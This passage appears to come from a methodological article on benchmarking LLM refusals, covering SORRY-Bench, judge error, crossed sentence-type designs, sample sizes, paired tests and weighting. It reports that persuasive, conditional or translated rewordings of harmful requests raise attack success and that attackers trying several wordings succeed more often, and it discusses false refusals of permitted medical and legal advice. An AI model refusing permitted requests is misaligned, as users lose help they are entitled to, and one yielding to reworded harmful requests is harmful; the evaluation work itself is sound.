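The 120 responses in the WildGuard check amount to about 15 for each of eight grammatical forms. If the judge were as accurate as assumed above, using eight successes and seven failures to correct an observed ASR of 40% on 100 prompts would give a margin of error of about ±19 points. With 100 successes and 100 failures, the margin would fall to about ±12 points, nearly all of it due to the small number of prompts. Doing this for all eight forms would require 1,600 human labels, unless an existing collection such as SORRY-Bench's human-labelled responses already covers the same forms and judge.

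An equal split between successes and failures is rarely the most efficient. Lee and colleagues show that the best ratio is approximately

m₀ / m₁ = (1/p − 1) × √[(1 − q₀) / (1 − q₁)]

If a judge has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.98, a tester who observes an ASR of 5% should label about seven failures for every success. At an ASR of 40%, the best ratio is about one failure for every two successes. A sentence type that models nearly always refuse therefore needs a different mix of labelled responses from one that often succeeds.

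## How to sample prompts: SORRY-Bench and a worked design

A tester can avoid many of these errors by planning the set of prompts before collecting it. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) does much of this planning for harmful requests. It balances the topics, rewords every request in 20 ways and includes thousands of responses labelled by hand. It has no safe prompts, but a tester can add them and extend the design.

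### Topics in SORRY-Bench

Xie and colleagues started with ten earlier datasets, including AdvBench and HarmBench. They drew up a list of topics and had GPT-4 sort the old prompts into it. Four of them read the prompts that didn't fit any topic and revised the list until it covered them all, which gave 44 topics. Fraud, hacking, sexual content and social stereotypes were heavily over-represented in the old datasets, and self-harm was about a third as common. An overall ASR computed on such data mostly reflects how a model treats the common topics.

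SORRY-Bench has ten requests for each topic, 440 in all. Nine researchers adapted older requests or wrote new ones, and only 26 are identical to earlier requests. The researchers left out requests that a model could answer safely, which should reduce labelling errors.

Using the same number of prompts for each topic is still a choice of weights, and some of the labels depend on policy. Five of the 44 topics cover advice that a model may be unqualified to give, such as help with a lease or with high blood pressure. Gemini 1.5 Flash refused all 50 of these requests. Many users would call those refusals false, but a model that answered all 50 would have an ASR of at least 11.4%, higher than the overall rate of the Gemini 1.5 models (under 10%). Xie and colleagues suggest that testers use only the topics that match their own policy.

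### Questions and other rewordings

All 440 original requests in SORRY-Bench are commands. Xie and colleagues chose this so that they could vary the wording separately. Their 20 variations add 8,800 prompts and cover six writing styles, five persuasion techniques, four encodings and five languages. One of the writing styles is the question, but none is specifically a statement or a conditional.

The researchers tested eight models on the variations, with one response per prompt. The table shows the ASR, which they call the fulfillment rate.

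| Model | Commands | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30% | 32% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16% | 15% |
| Llama 3 8B | 22% | 24% |
| Llama 3 70B | 35% | 34% |
| Gemma 7B | 18% | 17% |
| Vicuna 7B | 35% | 27% |
| Mistral 7B | 67% | 54% |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 68% | 57% |

Six of the eight models refused questions more often than commands, the opposite of what Klerings and colleagues found. The changes of one or two points could be chance, because the margin of error would be about ±3 points if a tenth of the requests got a different result when phrased as a question. The drops for Vicuna, Mistral and OpenChat are too large to be chance.

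The scoring may partly explain these results. Xie and colleagues judged every response against the original command, even when the model had received a question. If the command asked for a finished text and the question asked only for a general explanation, a complete answer to the question could count as a refusal. This rule keeps harmless answers from raising the ASR, but it also makes questions look safer whenever the rewording asks for less. The two studies also used different models, and Klerings and colleagues gave each model ten attempts. A tester therefore can't assume that questions will raise the ASR of a particular model.

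Persuasive wording raised the ASR of nearly every model, in one case by 67 points. Encoded prompts usually lowered it, because most models couldn't decode them and produced nonsense, which counts as a refusal. Three of the models also failed in languages they barely understood. Mistral 7B's ASR would be about 53% averaged over all 20 variations, compared with 67% on plain commands. The average is lower more because the model didn't understand some prompts than because it was more cautious, so averaging over many rewordings doesn't automatically make a test stricter.

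### The human labels

Six of the researchers labelled 7,040 responses, half of them to the original commands and half to reworded versions. They rated 30.4% as compliant. On 100 responses that all six labelled, the average kappa between pairs of annotators was 0.905.

Xie and colleagues used 2,640 of these labels to train judges and the rest to test them. A fine-tuned Mistral 7B had a kappa of 0.81 with the human labels. It had an advantage over ready-made judges because it had been trained on labelled responses to the same requests.

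On SORRY-Bench, WildGuard had a kappa of only 0.61. It recognised 97.7% of the compliant responses but 73.8% of the refusals. With 30.4% of responses compliant, these error rates would produce a measured compliance rate of about 48%. In the much smaller check by Klerings and colleagues, WildGuard recognised an estimated 86% of compliant responses and 98% of refusals, so its errors were mostly in the opposite direction.

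Different definitions probably explain some of this reversal. Xie and colleagues count a response as a refusal unless it directly helps with the request, so nonsense and vague discussion of the topic count as refusals even if the model never declines. A tester who corrects for judge error should therefore measure the error rates on the new responses rather than borrow them from another dataset.

### From harmful prompts to a crossed design

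Xie and colleagues acknowledge that a model that refuses everything would get the best possible score on SORRY-Bench, and they recommend also running XSTest or OR-Bench. But the original SORRY-Bench requests are all commands and XSTest's are all questions, so combining them would confuse the effect of the label with the effect of sentence type. The safe prompts need to have the same sentence types as the harmful ones.

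The design has to begin with the intended use. Suppose a developer wants to know how an English-language chatbot for the general public treats people who ask once and accept the answer. The developer's policy permits advice on medicine, law and similar subjects. These decisions settle several later ones:

- The users determine how much weight each sentence type should get.
- A single attempt calls for the ordinary ASR instead of ASR@10.
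- The policy determines the prompt labels, and here it removes five of SORRY-Bench's 44 topics.

The tester then crosses sentence type with prompt label, so that four sentence types and two labels give eight cells. Each of the 39 remaining topics should appear equally often in every cell. Otherwise, a difference between commands and questions could be due to topic, for example if more of the commands were about fraud and more of the questions were about self-harm.

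This design groups prompts into families of eight. Each family has a harmful request and a safe counterpart on the same topic, both written as a command, a question, a statement and a conditional. With 12 families per topic, there are 468 families and 3,744 prompts. Klerings and colleagues used the same structure with eight grammatical forms and 100 families.

### Meaning and near-duplicates

Rewording can change what a prompt asks for. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) rewrote each of 370 harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench as a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect or hypothetical question. An LLM judge rated the intent as preserved in 92% to 94% of prompts for each of the first three versions, but in only 82% of the indirect or hypothetical questions.

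The indirect questions lowered the ASR for three of the five models tested, by 12 points for DeepSeek-V3. Klerings and colleagues' conditionals, which are also hypothetical, raised the ASR for every model. Some of the drop may have occurred because the questions no longer asked for anything harmful. The judge that rated the intent also scored the responses, so the 82% figure is approximate.

People should therefore check the meaning of every version. If one version fails, the tester should rewrite it or remove the whole family, because removing only the failed version would leave the cells with different requests. Rewriting is usually better, because removing families shrinks the sample and favours requests that are easy to rephrase. If three rewordings passed at rates of 94%, 94% and 82% independently of one another, only about 72% of families would remain, and the tester would need to start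 with about 650 to end up with 468.

The tester should remove near-duplicates before rewording anything, since the versions within a family are meant to be similar. Xie and colleagues compared their requests with older ones by Jaccard similarity, which treats each prompt as a set of words:

J(A, B) = number of words in both prompts / number of words in either prompt

"Bake a loaf of bread" and "Bake two loaves of bread" are almost the same request, but they share only three of their seven distinct words, which gives a similarity of 0.43. Word overlap detects copies well but paraphrases poorly, so someone still has to read the prompts within each topic.

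### How many prompts each cell needs

For a rate *p* that a tester wants to estimate to within ±*d*, the usual formula for 95% confidence is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

For an ASR of 5% and a margin of two percentage points, this gives 3.84 × 0.0475 / 0.0004, or about 456 prompts per cell. The design above has 468. SORRY-Bench has 440 prompts in each variation, which is nearly enough. The benchmark of Klerings and colleagues has 100 prompts per form, which gives a margin of about ±4.3 points.

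| Expected rate | Prompts needed for ±2 points |
|---|---|
| 5% | 456 |
| 10% | 864 |
| 20% | 1,537 |
| 50% | 2,401 |

False refusal rates are often higher than 5%, so the same number of prompts estimates them less precisely. At a rate of 20%, 468 safe prompts give a margin of about ±3.6 points. The formula becomes inaccurate at low rates, where the interval should extend further above the estimate than below it. The Wilson method allows for this and gives an interval of 3.4% to 7.5% for 23 successes in 456 attempts.

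All these figures assume that the prompts are independent. Near-duplicates reduce the effective sample size, and the four versions of a request aren't independent either. The design has 3,744 prompts but only 468 families, so any estimate of uncertainty has to come from resampling whole families.

Repeating each request in all four sentence types also makes the overall average less precise than using a separate set of requests for each type. If every type had an ASR of 5%, the equally weighted average would have a margin of error of about ±1 point when results for the four versions of a request were unrelated, and ±2 points when they were always the same. In return, the tester gets a much better estimate of the differences between types.

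### Paired comparisons

McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947, compares two yes-or-no results for the same items. Suppose a model receives 200 harmful requests, each as a command and as a question, with these hypothetical results:

| | Answered as a question | Refused as a question |
|---|---|---|
| **Answered as a command** | 14 | 1 |
| **Refused as a command** | 9 | 176 |

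The ASR is 7.5% for commands (15 of 200) and 11.5% for questions (23 of 200). The test ignores the 190 requests with the same result in both forms. If grammar made no difference, each of the other ten would be equally likely to succeed only as a question or only as a command, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as nine to one, in either direction, is

p = 2 × (1 + 10) / 2¹⁰ = 0.021

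This would be fairly good evidence of a difference. If the tester had used 200 different requests for each form and found the same two rates, the usual test would give a p-value of about 0.17. The 95% interval for the difference would run from −2 to 10 points, compared with 1 to 7 points for the paired data.

The number of requests needed can be calculated in advance. Let *δ* be the true difference in ASR and *ψ* the share of requests with different results in the two forms. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level,

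n ≈ [1.96√ψ + 0.84√(ψ − δ²)]² / δ²

In the example, δ is 0.04 and ψ is 0.05, which gives about 243 requests, or 486 prompts. With different requests for each form, the tester would need about 840 per form, or roughly 1,700 prompts. The size of this reduction depends on how strongly a model's answers to a command and its matching question are correlated. If they were independent, ψ would be about 0.17 and pairing would not reduce the number of prompts.

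Zhou and colleagues compared each of the four new versions with the original on five models, in 20 tests. Only six differences remained significant after the Holm correction, which sets a stricter threshold for significance when there are many tests. Five of the six were decreases in the ASR. The one increase was for GPT-4o mini, which answered 24 requests only in Chinese and two only in the original English.

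The other 14 results don't establish that the wording had no effect. The typical test had 26 requests with different results. With so few, the test would have an 80% chance of finding an effect only if those requests split about 78% to 22% or more unevenly, even before the correction. A large set of requests can still contain very few informative ones, so a tester should run a small pilot to estimate ψ.

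### A form-only baseline

Before running any model, the tester can check whether a prompt's grammar predicts its label. The tester records each prompt's sentence type, tense, voice and polarity, then tries to predict from these alone whether the prompt is labelled harmful.

The idea comes from natural language inference, a task in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. In 2018, Suchin Gururangan et al. and Adam Poliak et al. separately trained classifiers that were given only the hypothesis. Without the premise, a classifier should do little better than guessing, which is right about 33% of the time. On SNLI, one of the main datasets for the task, Gururangan et al.'s classifier was right about 67% of the time. The hypothesis writers had often used negative words such as "nobody"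 in contradictions, so those words helped predict the label.

For sentence types, the best form-only prediction is simply the more common label within each type. In this invented dataset, it is right for 150 of 200 prompts, or 75%:

| Sentence type | Harmful | Safe | Prediction | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command | 80 | 30 | Harmful | 80 |
| Question | 15 | 60 | Safe | 60 |
| Statement | 5 | 10 | Safe | 10 |

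A combination of JailbreakBench's harmful commands and XSTest's safe questions would score 100%. The crossed design scores 50% because every sentence type contains as many harmful prompts as safe ones.

A score slightly above 50% can arise by chance, particularly with many grammatical categories. If 100 harmful and 100 safe prompts fell at random into four sentence types of 50 prompts each, the score would average about 55%. To check whether chance could explain a score, the tester can shuffle the labels a thousand times and count how often the shuffled data score as high as the real data.

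This baseline detects only a link between grammar and labels. It would also score 50% on a set made up entirely of commands, half harmful and half safe, even though such a set can't be used to test how a model responds to questions. It would also miss the alarming phrases that Golchin and Wetter found in AdvBench and HarmBench. A classifier that uses only word counts is a sensible second check, although it will always score somewhat above chance because harmful and safe requests must differ in some words.

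Fixing a leak in the dataset is better than removing it from a classifier later. When Fomin removed the 16 directions in Llama 3.1 8B's activations that best identified a prompt's source dataset, the probe's performance on unseen datasets fell by 1.75 points overall. It rose by 21 points on one dataset and fell by 34 on another. Signs of a prompt's source and signs of harm seem to overlap in the activations, so removing one can damage the other.

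### Checking the judge in every cell

Once the model has responded, people should label a sample from each of the eight cells, because a judge may be accurate on commands and inaccurate on conditionals. Zhou and colleagues did a similar check across languages, using an annotator's labels for 185 responses, and found a kappa of 0.92 for English, 0.82 for Chinese and 0.81 for mixed text. The 7,040 labels for SORRY-Bench took about 50 hours. At that speed, 100 labels per cell, or 800 in total, would take less than six hours.

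A purely random sample would be wasteful. At an ASR of 5%, it would contain only about five successes per 100 responses. The tester can instead label all the apparent successes and a random sample of the apparent refusals. Suppose the judge finds 23 successes among 468 responses, an ASR of 4.9%. People confirm 20 of them, then read 77 of the 445 apparent refusals and find two missed successes. Each response in that sample stands for 445 / 77, or 5.8, responses, so the estimated number of successes is

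20 + 2 × 5.8 = 31.6

This puts the ASR at 6.8%. But the estimate is based on only two missed successes, and the true number of missed successes could be from about three to 40. In this example, the next few hours of labelling should therefore go to apparent refusals. The same procedure works for the safe cells, where the judge's errors affect the false refusal rate.

### The sentence types of real prompts

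To combine the cells into one rate, the tester needs to know how people phrase their prompts. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) classified 2,000 English prompts from ShareChat, a collection of conversations that users made public. Users sent all of these prompts to ChatGPT, half in 2023 and half in 2025. LLMs suggested the labels, and the authors checked and corrected them. The percentages in the table are out of the prompts that asked for something, about 98% of the total. Around 1% combined a question with a command and count as both.

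| Form | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Command | 34.1% | 28.0% |
| Question asking for information | 32.3% | 31.4% |
| Question asking for a task | 8.5% | 5.2% |
| Statement | 17.6% | 19.8% |
| Sentence fragment | 4.3% | 9.0% |
| Pasted text with no instruction | 3.9% | 7.6% |

So commands were a minority even in 2023. In 2025, they made up about 44% of all commands and questions, if mixed prompts count as commands. The share was between 59% and 87% in the post-training data that Klerings and colleagues examined. The comparison is rough because the methods differ, but it suggests that both training data and benchmarks contain far more commands than ordinary use does.

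The figures have other limits. People may share conversations that are unusually successful or amusing. More than half of the prompts were follow-ups, which can be shorter because the context is already clear. Conditionals have no category of their own. Fragments and pasted text made up about a sixth of the prompts in 2025 but don't fit any of the four sentence types. A tester could add fragments as a fifth type, but pasted text often has no clear meaning without the earlier conversation.

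WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, two large public logs of chatbot conversations, would provide much bigger samples. A tester could run a parser over them, but the people in these logs may not be typical users. *How2Everything* (2026) compares the tasks in both logs with published figures for ChatGPT. Programming made up 4.2% of ChatGPT conversations, 13.2% of those in LMSYS-Chat-1M and 8.8% of those in WildChat. Requests for how-to advice made up 8.5%, 5.5% and 3.4%, respectively. People probably phrase requests for advice as questions more often than they do requests for code, so a skew in tasks is likely to skew the sentence types too. The tester could correct for this by counting sentence types within each task and weighting the tasks by their share in ordinary use.

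### Realistic, equal and worst-case weights

The choice of weights can matter more than the sampling error. The next table applies three kinds of weights to the counts that Klerings and colleagues published for Gemma 2 2B. The realistic weights are the 2025 shares, excluding fragments and pasted text: 33.7% commands, 42.6% questions and 23.8% statements. The share of conditionals is unknown, so the second row uses an assumed share of 5% of prompts.

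| Weights | ASR | False refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 5.8% | 21.6% |
| Realistic, with 5% conditionals | 6.7% | 20.9% |
| Equal for all four types | 9.6% | 19.3% |
| Worst type only | 24% (conditionals) | 30% (statements) |

Realistic weights are the right choice for the developer in the example, because only they estimate what ordinary users will experience. They suit the false refusal rate better than the ASR, because the ShareChat prompts are a sample of general use and people with harmful aims may phrase their requests differently. Realistic weights can also hide a serious weakness. If a model answered half of all harmful conditionals but conditionals made up only 2% of use, those answers would add only one percentage point to the ASR. The weights also go out of date, as the drop in commands between 2023 and 2025 shows.

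Equal weights need no data on users and let researchers compare results across studies. But the result depends on how the tester divides prompts into types, as the earlier figures for Gemma show. Equal weights also don't describe any real group of users, so they are mainly useful as a convention.

Worst-case weights suit a test of deliberate attacks, but the highest rate for any one type still underestimates the success of an attacker who can choose a different wording for each request. Zhou and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 14.9% of the harmful requests in the worst single version, which was the original English, and 27.8% in at least one of the five versions. Across the five models, the second figure was 3 to 13 points higher than the first.

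Trying five versions also gives a model five chances to answer, so some of this increase could be luck. Zhou and colleagues tested this by sending the original prompts to GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3 five times at the least random setting. The repeats produced no new harmful answers. They did not run this check on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the largest increase. Repetition would probably matter more at the more random settings most people use.

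The share of requests answered in at least one version also grows with the number of versions. On average, testing one version found 53% of the requests that a model answered in any of the five, and testing three found 85%. These percentages apply only to this set of five, three of which relied on the same Chinese translation software. Anyone who reports such a worst-case figure therefore has to state how many versions the tester tried and how different they were.

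For the developer's chatbot, the main result should be the two realistically weighted rates, along with the share of harmful requests that succeeded in at least one sentence type. The tester should also publish the number of prompts, refusals and human-checked labels in each of the eight cells. Other developers could then apply weights for their own users without rerunning the test.
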